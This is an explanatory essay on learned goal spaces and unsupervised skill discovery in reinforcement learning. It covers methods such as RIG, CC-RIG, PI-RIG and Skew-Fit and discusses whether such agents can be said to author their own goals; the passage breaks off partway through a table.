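# Learned goal spaces and unsupervised skill discovery: does the agent become the author of its goals?

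## What is a goal space, and what would it mean for an agent to be its author?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Usually an engineer specifies what earns the reward, and the agent learns a single task. Since about 2009, researchers in developmental robotics, a field modelled on how children learn, have also built agents that practise many goals and choose which one to practise next. A goal space is the set of goals such an agent can set itself, together with a way of representing each one. Engineers at first designed these spaces by hand, but later agents learn them, for instance from camera images. This raises the partly technical and partly philosophical question of whether such an agent becomes the author of its goals, or whether their authors are still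 the people who chose its sensors, its network and the quantity its training maximises.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents no task and let them state their own goals in English. Most of the agents discussed here, by contrast, do not use language. Their goals are short lists of numbers, which makes it easier to see where the goals came from.

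### A robot arm and a ball

Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, describe a simulated arm with seven joints and a ball that sticks to the arm's tip on contact. Twenty-one numbers specify each movement of the arm. If the program tries movements at random, very few touch the ball, so it learns almost nothing about moving the ball. It learns more by practicing with goals. The program draws a goal position for the ball, finds the past movement that left the ball nearest to that position, repeats that movement with small random changes, and stores where the ball ended up before drawing another goal. A miss is still useful, because an attempt to move the ball to the right may reveal how to move it to the left.

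The arm picks its own goals, but only in a rather weak sense. It draws two random numbers, and an engineer had already decided that goals are positions of the ball. Péré and colleagues remark that one could equally take the ball's whole trajectory as the goal instead.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, such as the angles of the joints and the position of the ball. An *action* is a motor command. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over an attempt. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so the same network pushes the ball left under one goal and right under another. Researchers write it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned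 Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Early systems trained a separate policy for each goal. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues showed that a single network could take the goal as an input and also handle new goals.

The reward has to depend on the goal too. *ACDC* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, uses the usual form. A function φ converts each state into the goal which that state achieves. If φ(s) lies within some tolerance of the goal g, the reward is 0; otherwise it is −1, so the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly and staying there. In the ball example, the engineer has chosen a φ that keeps only the ball's two coordinates. Two states with the ball in the same place therefore count as the same outcome, whether the arm is folded or stretched, and the agent cannot set itself the goal of folding its arm, however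 long it practises.

Since φ assigns an achieved goal to every state, a failed attempt at one goal is also a successful attempt at another. Designers use this in hindsight relabelling, where they relabel old attempts with the goals those attempts reached and train the agent on them again. Colas and colleagues credit this technique with much of the recent interest in goal-conditioned methods, because it lets an agent learn from far fewer attempts.

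### Four things an agent may receive or learn

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code together with a function that measures progress towards what the code stands for. The function is necessary because a code such as (0.3, 0.8) only becomes a goal when something scores how close the world is to it. An agent that practises on many goals needs four things besides its policy, and a designer can supply each of them or leave it to training.

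A goal space first needs a *representation*, a way of writing goals down. Two coordinates are enough to specify where a ball should go. Some agents instead use the index of an item in a list, an English sentence such as "grow any blue object", or a code that a network has extracted from an image.

It also needs some way to tell which codes are valid, meaning that they correspond to goals. Colas and colleagues call the set of valid codes the *support* of the goal distribution. A valid goal may still be unachievable. In the simulation of Péré and colleagues, the ball could appear anywhere in a square of side two, but the arm could move it only within the disc of radius one inside that square, so a little over a fifth of the positions were out of reach. Where the support comes from past experience, the agent draws only goals that lie among those it has already met. Goals expressed as sentences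 loosen this limit somewhat, because an agent can recombine familiar words into a sentence it has never come across.

The *goal distribution* gives the probability with which the agent picks each valid goal for practice. The simplest rule gives every goal the same probability. Other rules favour goals of intermediate difficulty, goals in rarely visited regions, or goals on which the agent's performance is changing fastest.

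The last component is the *goal-conditioned reward*, the function that scores success. With a ball, it is the distance in centimetres between the ball and its target. An agent may instead learn this function, for example by training a network to estimate how many steps separate one state from another.

Most systems learn few of these. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that most goal-conditioned methods still use goals specified in advance. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still lists how to represent goals as one of the central questions, at least for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

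Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas and colleagues use the word in a stricter and a looser sense. In their list of definitions, an autotelic agent generates both its goals and its learning signals. Later they apply the word to any system that merely selects its goals, even when a designer has supplied the representation, the support and the reward. The arm with its hand-made ball positions is autotelic in the looser sense.

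Colas and colleagues' own example, the game-playing program Agent57, shows how easy the looser test is to pass. At the start of each attempt, a mechanism in Agent57 chooses how to balance the game's score against a bonus for exploration. Its developers did not speak of goals. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism as part of the agent and the balance as a goal. This only redraws the boundary of the agent, without changing any code, and it would be odd if an agent could become the author of its goals that way.

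Agents at the upper end of the scale set their own goals and also learn their own goal-conditioned reward. According to the survey, these "can be considered as complete autotelic RL algorithms". DIAYN, which discovers behaviours that an observer can tell apart by their effects, meets this criterion. RIG and Skew-Fit do not, because they learn a goal space from images but score success by a fixed distance in that space. "Complete" therefore describes which parts of the algorithm are learned in training. It leaves open who chose the objective, the quantity that training maximises, so it does not imply that the designer no longer has a role.

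### The claim that an engineered goal space limits autonomy

Péré and colleagues proposed that agents learn their goal spaces because, to their knowledge, every earlier system of this kind had used one designed by an engineer, "limiting the autonomy of the system". They also argued that a designer may not understand the space in which the robot is learning, or know what the robot can and cannot do there. Their agent first watches the world change without acting, and a network compresses the camera images into a few numbers. The agent then picks goals from the space of those numbers and practises reaching them, as in earlier systems. In their simulations, some of the learned spaces supported exploration about as well as the engineered one did.

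"Autonomy" in this claim means freedom from repeated engineering. In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021), who applied the method to a physical arm, explain that with engineered spaces, somebody has to design a new space for each new environment and write software that extracts the relevant features from the sensors. A learned space brings more of this autonomy, and good exploration in a learned space is the right evidence that it does. But a machine can need no further help from its makers, as a washing machine needs none between loads, and still pursue only what they arranged for it to pursue.

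A second meaning comes from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). By their definition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning. An arm that has learned from images that balls move in two dimensions is more autonomous in this sense than one whose engineer built in that knowledge.

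In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) note that autonomy etymologically means deciding one's own rules. They adopt a weaker notion because they think an agent that decided everything by itself, with no regard for human needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They equate autonomy with autotelicity, which means setting one's own goals and learning to reach them from one's own signals. On this definition, an agent remains autonomous even if people shape its goal representations, or how it samples goals, through teaching. This may well be a sensible aim for engineering, but it leaves open who wrote the agent's goals.

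### Latent spaces and variational autoencoders

Raw camera images make poor goals. In the simulation of Péré and colleagues, each image has 4,900 pixels (70 by 70), although only the position of a ball changes. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues point out that noise alone can make two images differ a good deal even when the ball is in the same place. The distance between images is also a poor measure of how far the ball has moved, because once it has moved by more than its own width, the number of differing pixels stays the same however much farther it rolls.

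An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks that removes the redundancy. The encoder turns an image into a few numbers, perhaps two, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. With only two numbers available, they have to encode what matters most for rebuilding the image, which in this scene is the position of the ball. The two numbers are the *latent code* of the image, and the set of possible codes is the *latent space*. Nobody labels the coordinates, and they may not separate neatly into one for "left to right" and one for "near to far".

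A plain autoencoder is poorly suited to an agent that must draw goals at random. Its codes may gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and a code from an empty region may decode to a smear that matches no possible scene. The *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), addresses this by making the codes partly random. For each image, its encoder gives an average and a spread for every coordinate, and the code is drawn at random from the bell curves these describe. The decoder must therefore rebuild the image from a slightly altered code, so neighbouring codes come to represent similar scenes. Training also adds a penalty that grows as these bell curves depart from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The penalty pulls the codes into a single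 cloud, while training the network to rebuild images accurately keeps different scenes apart within it.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how, after training, anyone can generate a new image by drawing a code from the standard bell curve and decoding it. An agent can set itself a goal in the same way. The code represents the goal, the region the codes occupy determines which goals are valid, and the bell curve sets how often each is picked. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues compute the score as the distance between the goal's code and the code of what the camera records after the attempt. The trained network and this distance measure together supply all four parts of the scheme of Colas and colleagues.

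However, the design's assumptions still affect the goal space. Péré and colleagues warn that the bell curve suits some quantities badly, including periodic ones. For example, an arrow pointing at 359 degrees and one pointing at 1 degree face almost the same direction, but the two values are at opposite ends of a line from 0 to 360.

### Mutual information, with two skills and two rooms

DIAYN and its successors begin elsewhere, with a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a robot has two skills, A and B, and tosses a fair coin to decide which to carry out. An observer who did not see the coin is uncertain about the skill by exactly one *bit*, the amount that one well-chosen yes-or-no question resolves. The observer then learns which of two rooms the robot ended up in. *Mutual information* is the amount by which this news reduces the uncertainty. With Z for the skill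 and S for the state, here the room,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill beforehand and H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the room is known. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a robot is equally likely to use skill A or skill B, and A always leads to the left room and B to the right, an observer can tell the skill from the room, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each skill leads to the wrong room one time in ten, an observer who finds the robot on the left can be only 90 per cent sure that it carried out A. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) derives this standard result for a noisy telegraph-like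 channel with two equally likely inputs and a fixed rate of error.

| How often each skill reaches its own room | Uncertainty left about the skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 3 times in 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Mutual information also falls when the robot uses its skills unevenly. If both skills are perfectly reliable but the robot carries out A nine times in ten, the uncertainty about which skill it used is only 0.47 bits, so observing the room can provide no more information than that. An agent that maximises mutual information is therefore under pressure to use its skills evenly and to make each of them recognisable by its results. Mutual information is the same in either direction, so maximising it also means, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes for goals and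 future states, that the states should vary widely overall but be predictable once the goal is known. Colas and colleagues use the formula to connect the two families of methods. An agent that draws diverse goals raises the first term, H(Z), and an agent that encodes goals with a VAE lowers the second.

Two features of the measure matter for authorship. First, it doesn't reflect what distinguishes the skills, so if they swapped rooms, the result would still be 1 bit. Second, it depends on what S records, which somebody has to decide. Suppose both skills end in the left room, A by the window and B by the door. If S is the room, the mutual information is zero and the two skills count as one. If S is the exact position, the mutual information is 1 bit and they count as two.

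### Source, control and endorsement

Calling someone the author of a plan can mean that the plan originated with them, that they shaped it as it developed, or that they endorse it. We use one word for all three because they usually occur together, but in a learning machine they can separate. Suppose a robot arm collects its own images by pushing a ball around, then learns a latent space from them. The arm's actions helped form the space, but the space may represent a ball at all only because a person aimed the camera at one. Nothing in this example implies that the arm could judge the resulting space to be flawed.

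*Source* concerns what made the space contain these goals and not others. This criterion can't require that nothing outside the agent contributed, since no child would meet it. The useful evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. If a designer trains two different networks, or pursues two different objectives, on the same images and the resulting spaces differ, the difference comes from the design. If identical agents in different surroundings develop different spaces, the difference comes from what they encountered. For some methods, one can also ask mathematically whether the data and the objective together determine the representation uniquely, up to a stated kind of change such as a rotation. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Where it holds, the agent's training could have produced essentially only one representation. Some design choices only exclude goals. A robot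 without a microphone will never make a goal of a sound, but the missing microphone does not determine which of the visible goals it acquires.

*Control* concerns whether the agent's own actions shaped the space, which depends on who gathered the data and when learning stopped. In the two-stage method of Péré and colleagues, the agent learns the space before it has moved anything, and the space then stays frozen. In the general procedure that Colas and colleagues describe, the agent keeps updating its goal representations from its own attempts. An experimenter could let one agent pursue its own goals while another of the same design moves at random, then compare the spaces they end up with. If the spaces match, pursuing goals made no difference to them. A difference would show influence, but evidence of control would also have to show that the space changed in a way that depended on what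 the agent was trying to achieve.

*Endorsement* is the question of whether the agent can assess its goal space and revise it in light of that assessment. Change alone is not enough, because ordinary training constantly changes the latent codes, always using the same measure of error. Endorsement requires a process in the system that evaluates the goals themselves, or the objective behind them, and whose result affects what the agent does next. The surveyed agents that track their own progress are a borderline case. They practise less on goals that prove too easy or impossible, which looks like a judgement about goals, but the designer chose the criterion, and the agents revise how often a goal comes up without evaluating whether it is worth having. Whether that could ever amount to endorsement depends on what assessment requires, and philosophers of autonomy disagree about this. Stronger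 evidence would be an agent that gave up a goal its objective still rewarded, together with some account of the process that led it to do so.

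## How does an agent learn a goal space from images?

Two methods from 2018 were the first to draw a robot's goals from a space that a network has learned from camera images. In the simulations of Péré and colleagues, the agent learns the space by watching before it starts to act. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a physical arm with a related method, RIG, which keeps adjusting the space while the arm practises. The methods differ in where the images come from, which matters a good deal for whether the agent has any part in shaping its goals.

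### Watching first and practising later

In Péré and colleagues' experiment, a network learns to compress 10,000 images of the ball into short codes before the simulated arm first moves. The program then estimates how densely the codes fill each part of the latent space by centring a small bell curve on every code and adding the curves. The total is high where many codes lie close together and almost zero where there are none. The program draws its goals from this estimate, so it rarely picks a code that corresponds to no possible scene.

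Practice begins with 100 random movements and continues for 5,000 attempts, most of which aim at a goal.

Péré and colleagues generated the training images by placing the ball uniformly at random in a square, rather than having the arm move it, and rendering each scene without the arm. They compare this stage to the first weeks of infancy, when babies can hardly move anything and spend much of their time watching other people. The analogy is a fair reason to separate the two stages, and adults do arrange much of what a baby sees. But an adult playing with a toy does not put it in every position equally often, and the adult's hands are in view. In the simulated images only the ball's position changed, so any method that compresses them well has to encode that position. Because the arm never appears in the images, it cannot appear in the goals. By choosing the data, the experimenters settled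 much of what an engineer would otherwise settle by choosing coordinates.

To judge exploration, Péré and colleagues measured how evenly the ball's final positions covered the area within the arm's reach. They laid a grid over the scene, with 30 cells along each side, and computed

KLC = Σᵢ E(i) log(E(i) / A(i)),

where E(i) is the share of attempts that left the ball in cell i and A(i) is the share that cell would have under perfectly even coverage. The result is zero when coverage is even, and it grows as the ball keeps ending up in the same places. If there were only two reachable cells, an agent that always left the ball in the same one would score log 2, or about 0.69.

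On this measure, agents with learned goal spaces roughly matched or beat an agent whose goals were the ball's true coordinates, and they did far better than an agent that moved at random. The exception was an agent that used a VAE variant with a more flexible distribution of codes. It found few movements that touched the ball. In the individual runs that Péré and colleagues show, the agent with an ordinary VAE found about 2,400 movements that moved the ball, while the agent with the true coordinates found about 1,600.

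The arm may have explored better with the VAE's goal space than with the ball's coordinates partly because the learned space matched the arm's abilities less well, so the result does not show that the VAE found a better description of the ball. The experimenters also chose how many numbers each code should have, and with the ball the VAE did better with ten than with two, although two are enough to give a position. Péré and colleagues attribute this to goals that the arm cannot reach. The training images included positions beyond the arm's range, and with more dimensions a larger share of the goals is out of reach. When the arm tries for such goals, it keeps pushing the ball towards the edge of its range and discovers new movements on the way.

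### A second ball that the arm cannot move

A scene with one object on an empty background is easy to compress. Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, added a second ball, which moves randomly and which the arm cannot grasp. They again supplied the training images themselves, placing both balls uniformly at random.

In such a scene it matters whether the latent space is *disentangled*, meaning that each coordinate responds to only one property of the scene. One coordinate might give the horizontal position of the movable ball, and another that of the wandering ball. In an entangled space each coordinate mixes the two, so its value changes even when the arm has done nothing. To get a disentangled space, Laversanne-Finot and colleagues used a β-VAE, which multiplies the VAE's penalty for departing from the standard bell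 curve by a factor β. They set β to 150 for the disentangled space and to 1 for an entangled space used for comparison.

They then divided the ten coordinates into five pairs, which they call modules. The agent picks a module and then a goal within it, so it can try to change two coordinates while ignoring the other eight. It favours modules in which it is making progress. Suppose the outcome of the most similar earlier attempt lies 0.5 from the current goal and the new outcome lies 0.3 from it. The progress is 0.2, and a running average of such differences gives the interest Υ of the module. With N modules, the probability of picking module i is

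p(i) = 0.9 × Υᵢ / Σₖ Υₖ + 0.1 / N,

so the agent still picks at random one time in ten.

Laversanne-Finot and colleagues ran 20 trials of 10,000 attempts for each kind of agent and counted how many of 900 grid cells the movable ball reached. Agents explored better with the disentangled space than with the entangled one, with or without modules. With modules, the disentangled space did as well as a hand-made space that listed the two balls' positions separately. In the entangled space, modules made exploration worse. Each module held only part of the information about the movable ball, along with noise from the other ball, and the agent repeated movements that had no effect because goals and outcomes sometimes matched by chance.

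In the disentangled space, interest was high only for the coordinates that encoded the movable ball. The agent therefore concentrated on what it could affect, even though it had no labels identifying that ball. This gave it limited control over its goals, since its successes changed how often it practised each one, but the space itself stayed frozen. The agent also had no concept of a ball, because the experimenters worked out which coordinates belonged to which object.

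The difference in the balls' sizes also helped the network separate them. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues slowly raised the amount of information the codes could carry during training. They explain that the network encodes the larger ball first because leaving it out spoils the rebuilt image more, and that when the network later encodes the smaller ball, it tends to use different coordinates. This explanation would not apply to two balls of the same size, and unsupervised training does not guarantee such a separation in general.

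### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair and colleagues designed RIG ("reinforcement learning with imagined goals") for a robot that should later be able to recreate any arrangement a user shows it in a picture. Nobody knows in advance which pictures users will choose, so the robot practises on goals of its own, which it "imagines" by drawing codes at random. It does not need a picture of the goal, although the decoder can produce one for people to look at.

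RIG starts by collecting images while the arm moves at random, and trains a β-VAE on them. For an image s with code z, training maximises

L = E[log p(s | z)] − β D(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder, given the code, assigns a high probability to the original image. In the second term, q(z | s) is the bell curve that the encoder gives for this image and p(z) is the standard bell curve. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two curves coincide and grows as they differ more. Nair and colleagues set β to 5 and found that values from about 1 to 10 worked. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues point out that with a very large β, the codes may omit some features of the scene, in which case the agent cannot aim at them.

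Even after training, the codes of real images do not fill the standard bell curve exactly. RIG therefore fits another bell curve to them, with its own average and spread for each coordinate, and draws goals from that one. At the start of an attempt it draws a goal code z_g. The encoder turns each camera image into a code z, and the policy chooses the arm's next action from z and z_g alone. The reward is

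r = −‖z − z_g‖,

the negative of the straight-line distance between the code that the action leads to and the code of the goal.

Suppose each code has two coordinates, the arm's action leads to an image with the code (0.2, −1.0), and the goal is (1.0, −0.4). The differences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0 and the reward is −1.0. If the next action brings the code halfway to the goal, to (0.6, −0.7), the reward rises to −0.5. Because the reward is calculated from the codes alone, moving a puck affects it only to the extent that the code changes.

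Nair and colleagues also tried a distance that gives the coordinates different weights. If the first coordinate counted four times as much in the sum, the distance in the example would be √(4 × 0.64 + 0.36), or about 1.7, and progress along that coordinate would earn more reward. There is a good theoretical case for basing the weights on the encoder's certainty about each coordinate, because the reward then reflects how probable the goal code is under the encoder, given the current image. In practice, the plain distance worked better. Nair and colleagues suspect that the weights made some rewards extremely large where the encoder was very certain. They chose the plain distance for its performance, and that choice helps define what counts as "close to the goal" for the robot.

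The policy learns with the help of another network, Q, which estimates the total reward still to come if the arm takes action a at code z while pursuing the goal z_g. Training moves each estimate closer to

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′, z_g),

which is the reward for one step plus the best estimate available from the next code, z′. The factor γ, 0.99 in RIG, makes later rewards count slightly less. This formula is valid for any goal, so RIG can relabel its recorded steps. The step to (0.2, −1.0) in the example earned −1.0 under its original goal, but under the goal (0.2, −0.6) it would earn −0.4. Half of the goals for this relabelling are new draws from the fitted bell curve, and the other half, as in ordinary hindsight relabelling, are codes that the arm reached later in the same attempt.

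As the arm practices, it eventually reaches places that the first images didn't show, and the encoder's codes for those places may be arbitrary. RIG therefore retrains the VAE periodically on a mixture of the original images and images from practice.

### What RIG could do

In simulation, 100 images were enough to train the first VAE for reaching, and Nair and colleagues used 10,000 for harder tasks such as pushing a puck or opening a door. On a physical arm, RIG learned to reach target positions in about an hour of interaction, or 10,000 steps, and to push a puck in about 25,000 steps. In 15 tests, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for the baseline, hindsight experience replay.

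The setup of the baselines helps explain the size of that gap. In this comparison, hindsight experience replay worked directly on the images, used the difference between pixels as its reward, and relabelled steps only with states from the same attempt. No earlier method could learn to reach many different goal images without a reward based on true positions, so Nair and colleagues had to adapt the baselines. They were fairly generous, giving the other methods real goal images to practise on. Even so, the result is mainly evidence that distances between codes make a better reward than distances between pixels. Separate tests on the simulated pushing task support this, because RIG learned more slowly when its reward used pixel differences instead of distances between codes. RIG also did worse when it used only one of its two sources of new goals for relabelling.

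In all these tests an experimenter supplied the goal, so RIG's own goals serve as practice for goals that other people will set. Its latent space can also serve other people's purposes more directly. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) reuses RIG's latent space and its way of training a goal-reaching policy, and adds a second policy above it. The second policy receives an instruction such as "move blue puck North" and picks latent goals that should carry it out. Its reward depends on how far the objects are from where the instruction requires them to be. Learning a goal space does not by itself determine who will choose from it, since the agent learns the space in both systems, but RIG draws its goals at random and here an instruction governs the choice.

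### When the agent gathers its own images

In another experiment, Nair and colleagues left out the initial set of images. The VAE started untrained, and after every 3,000 steps they trained it on all the images the arm had recorded so far. In simulation, the arm still learned to reach its goals well, and did much better than an arm whose VAE stayed untrained. The pushing task was slightly easier than in the main experiments because the goals covered only three quarters of the original width.

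This version of RIG has a loop that the two-stage method lacks. The arm draws a goal from its current space, its attempt produces new images, and training on those images changes the space from which it draws later goals. What the arm does can therefore affect which goals it can set. This makes control possible, but the experiment is weak evidence that it occurred, because Nair and colleagues measured how close the arm came to the test goals and did not check whether the space differed from one trained on random movements. The pretrained version also performed well, so the source of the images may have made little difference in tasks this simple. RIG also tends to set goals that resemble what it has often seen, because it fits its bell curve to past images. The later method Skew-Fit counters this tendency by giving rare images more weight.

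*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) provides a more informative comparison, although its agent is not a robot. The agent explores Lenia, a simulated grid of cells in which each cell's activity depends on its neighbours. It chooses the starting pattern and the rule settings, then observes the grid 200 steps later. Some patterns form compact shapes that resemble microscopic animals, while others spread over the whole grid. Like the simulated arm, the agent pursues a goal by varying the past experiment whose result came closest to it.

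Reinke and colleagues gave otherwise identical agents different goal spaces. One agent used five hand-defined features, such as the total activity and the asymmetry of the pattern. Another used a VAE trained in advance on 558 patterns, half of them "animals" that a human expert had found. A third started with a randomly initialized VAE and repeatedly trained it on the agent's own discoveries, re-encoding all past results each time so that they stayed comparable with new goals. The last agent used a VAE with random weights that was never trained. Each agent ran 5,000 experiments, of which the first 1,000 were random, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times.

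The agent that trained on its own discoveries found as wide a variety of patterns as the agent that started from the expert's examples. An agent whose weights stayed random did no better than random search, so the training was essential. Reinke and colleagues also argue that training in advance makes an agent less likely to find patterns unlike its examples. Their results are fairly good evidence that an agent can build a useful goal space without anyone selecting examples for it.

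The same experiment shows how strongly the type of network can influence what an agent pursues. Both agents with trained VAEs found a greater variety of animals than the agent with hand-defined features, but no greater variety of other patterns. Reinke and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's difficulty with sharp detail. A blurred image preserves an animal's outline but loses the fine texture that distinguishes one grid-filling pattern from another. The VAE that learned from the agent's own discoveries therefore favoured animals even though no training examples singled them out. The measure of variety may have exaggerated the effect somewhat, since Reinke and colleagues based it partly on the codes of another VAE.

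A year later, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, studied this bias in the same simulated world. They found that an agent's discoveries are diverse when measured in its own goal space, whether hand-defined or learned, but much less diverse when measured in other spaces. Their alternative, HOLMES, begins with a single VAE. When the VAE's reconstruction error stops falling, the program freezes it, sorts the patterns found so far into two clusters and starts a new VAE for each cluster. The new VAEs can split again later. The agent's discoveries therefore affect when and where the goal space branches, which gives the agent's history a larger role than in a single space that keeps training.

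The designers still choose the rule for splitting, but HOLMES also makes it easy for a user to guide some of the exploration. After each split, exploration can pause while the user scores the branches, and the agent then sets more of its goals in the branches with high scores. Etcheverry and colleagues tested this with simulated users, one interested in compact patterns and another in patterns like an animal's stripes and spots. A small amount of feedback was enough to redirect the search. They consider this an advantage because they want to build an assistant for scientists, and because they deny that there is a single correct standard of interesting variety for the agent to discover by itself.

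### Goals that the agent cannot reach

RIG does not check whether a goal is possible in the current scene. In their follow-up paper, *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) tested RIG in a simulation where the puck had a new colour on every attempt. RIG might set a goal with a red puck on the left when the only puck on the table was blue. In this simulation, it never improved on its initial random policy.

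The revised method, CC-RIG, also gives the network the first image of each attempt, called the context. The network can use the context without penalty when it rebuilds later images, but any other information has to go through a code that is subject to the usual VAE penalty. Training therefore favours taking the colour and background from the context and using the code only for what changes during the attempt, such as the puck's position. To set a goal, the agent draws a new code and keeps the context of the current scene, so if the current puck is blue, the goal is a blue puck in a different place.

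In simulation, CC-RIG performed almost as well as an agent given the true positions. Its improvement over RIG was smaller on a physical arm that pushed 20 different objects, one at a time. The robot learned mainly from about three hours of random interaction, and in ten tests CC-RIG left the objects a median of 14.0 cm from their targets, compared with 17.1 cm for RIG. With standard deviations of 7 to 8 cm, this difference is not very reliable. Objects absent from the training data ended up closer, at 11.5 cm, so the method at least seems to work on new objects.

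CC-RIG treats whatever changes during an attempt as something the arm might aim to change. This is a sensible approximation, but the designers chose it and the agent has no way to revise it. It rules out an object's colour as a goal, and it might well allow the position of something that moves by itself, like the wandering ball in the earlier simulation. Such distractions can trap an agent that seeks novelty, which may get stuck in front of a television that shows an endless series of unpredictable pictures. Another method, *GRIMGEP* (2020), addresses this problem by estimating from images where the agent is making progress and directing its goals there. Current research still refers to these methods. For example, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), on pre-training with self-imposed goals, cites both RIG and *GRIMGEP*.

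Some goals are impossible in any scene. Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, complain that RIG may imagine objects that float in mid-air or pass through solid surfaces, and that the robot wastes time trying to bring this about. Their variant, PI-RIG, divides each code into one part for the physical state of the objects and another for the appearance of the scene. Physical laws that the designers have written in constrain the first part, and training can also use labels for some of the physical quantities. The program then draws several candidate goals and selects among them, so that the probability of a goal z_g in state s is proportional to

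p(z_g) × P(z_g) × R(z_g | s).

Here p is the VAE's bell curve, P scores how physically plausible the goal is, and R estimates whether the robot can reach it from its current state.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives the final distance from the target, without units; smaller is better. The last row is for an agent with direct access to the true state.

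| Method | Pushing | Reaching | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-RIG | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.163 |
| RIG | 0.144 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| CC-RIG | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.379 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| True state | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

PI-RIG improved on RIG in all three tasks, though only slightly in pushing. Nguyen and colleagues describe its pushing result as the best among the learning methods, but by these figures Skew-Fit left the puck closer to the target. The evidence that physical constraints help is strongest for reaching, where the distance fell by almost half.

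The constraints also bring back some of the engineering that learned goal spaces were meant to avoid. PI-RIG needs a different set for each task: friction and contact for pushing, joint limits for reaching, and gravity and grasping for picking things up. Its robot sets fewer absurd goals because its designers built in facts about the world that RIG had to learn from images.

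## How does Skew-Fit decide which goals to set?

An agent that draws its goals from what it has already seen tends to keep practising near its starting point. A robot arm beside a closed door records thousands of images of the door closed and very few of it open. If the arm fits a model to those images and draws goals from the model, nearly every goal shows a closed door, and pursuing those goals produces more images of a closed door. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, observed this when they trained RIG without an initial set of images. Their method keeps RIG's way of reaching goals but gives rarely visited states more weight when fitting the model that goals are drawn from.

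### Diverse goals that the agent can reach

An agent that has no task yet could simply try to end its attempts in as many different states as possible. In the terms of information theory, it would maximise the entropy H(S), the uncertainty about where it will end up. Pong and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a person who later wants the door half open would have no way of asking for it. The goal should also determine the state. The two requirements together give the mutual information between the final state S and the goal G, which one can write in two ways:

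I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The right-hand form is easier to train. The agent should set diverse goals, which raises H(G), and learn to reach them, which lowers H(G|S). Pong and colleagues complain that a number of earlier methods ignored the H(G) term. The term matters because an agent that only ever sets one goal scores 0, however reliably it reaches that goal.

Skew-Fit uses RIG to learn how to reach goals. The most diverse goal distribution is the uniform one, which gives every valid state the same density, but the agent does not know which states are valid. In the simulated arm experiments, the agent sees images of 48 by 48 pixels, and almost all possible images of that size are noise that no camera would record. The agent has to act and observe the results to find out which images occur.

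### Giving rare states more weight

Each round of Skew-Fit begins with a model q, in practice RIG's VAE, which assigns a density to every image. The agent draws goals, pursues them, and stores the states it visits. It then gives each stored state s the weight

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0,

so that a state with a low density receives a high weight. Next it resamples the stored states in proportion to their weights and trains the model on this skewed sample. The new model supplies the densities for the next round. The agent can draw its next goals from the model or directly from the skewed sample, and Pong and colleagues found that both worked well. In the second case the agent's goals are images it has actually recorded, which it now remembers instead of imagining.

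Suppose there are only three places, 80 per cent of the agent's visits have been to the nearest one, and the model's density estimates are exact.

| Place | Share of visits | Weight, α = −0.5 | New share, α = −0.5 | New share, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
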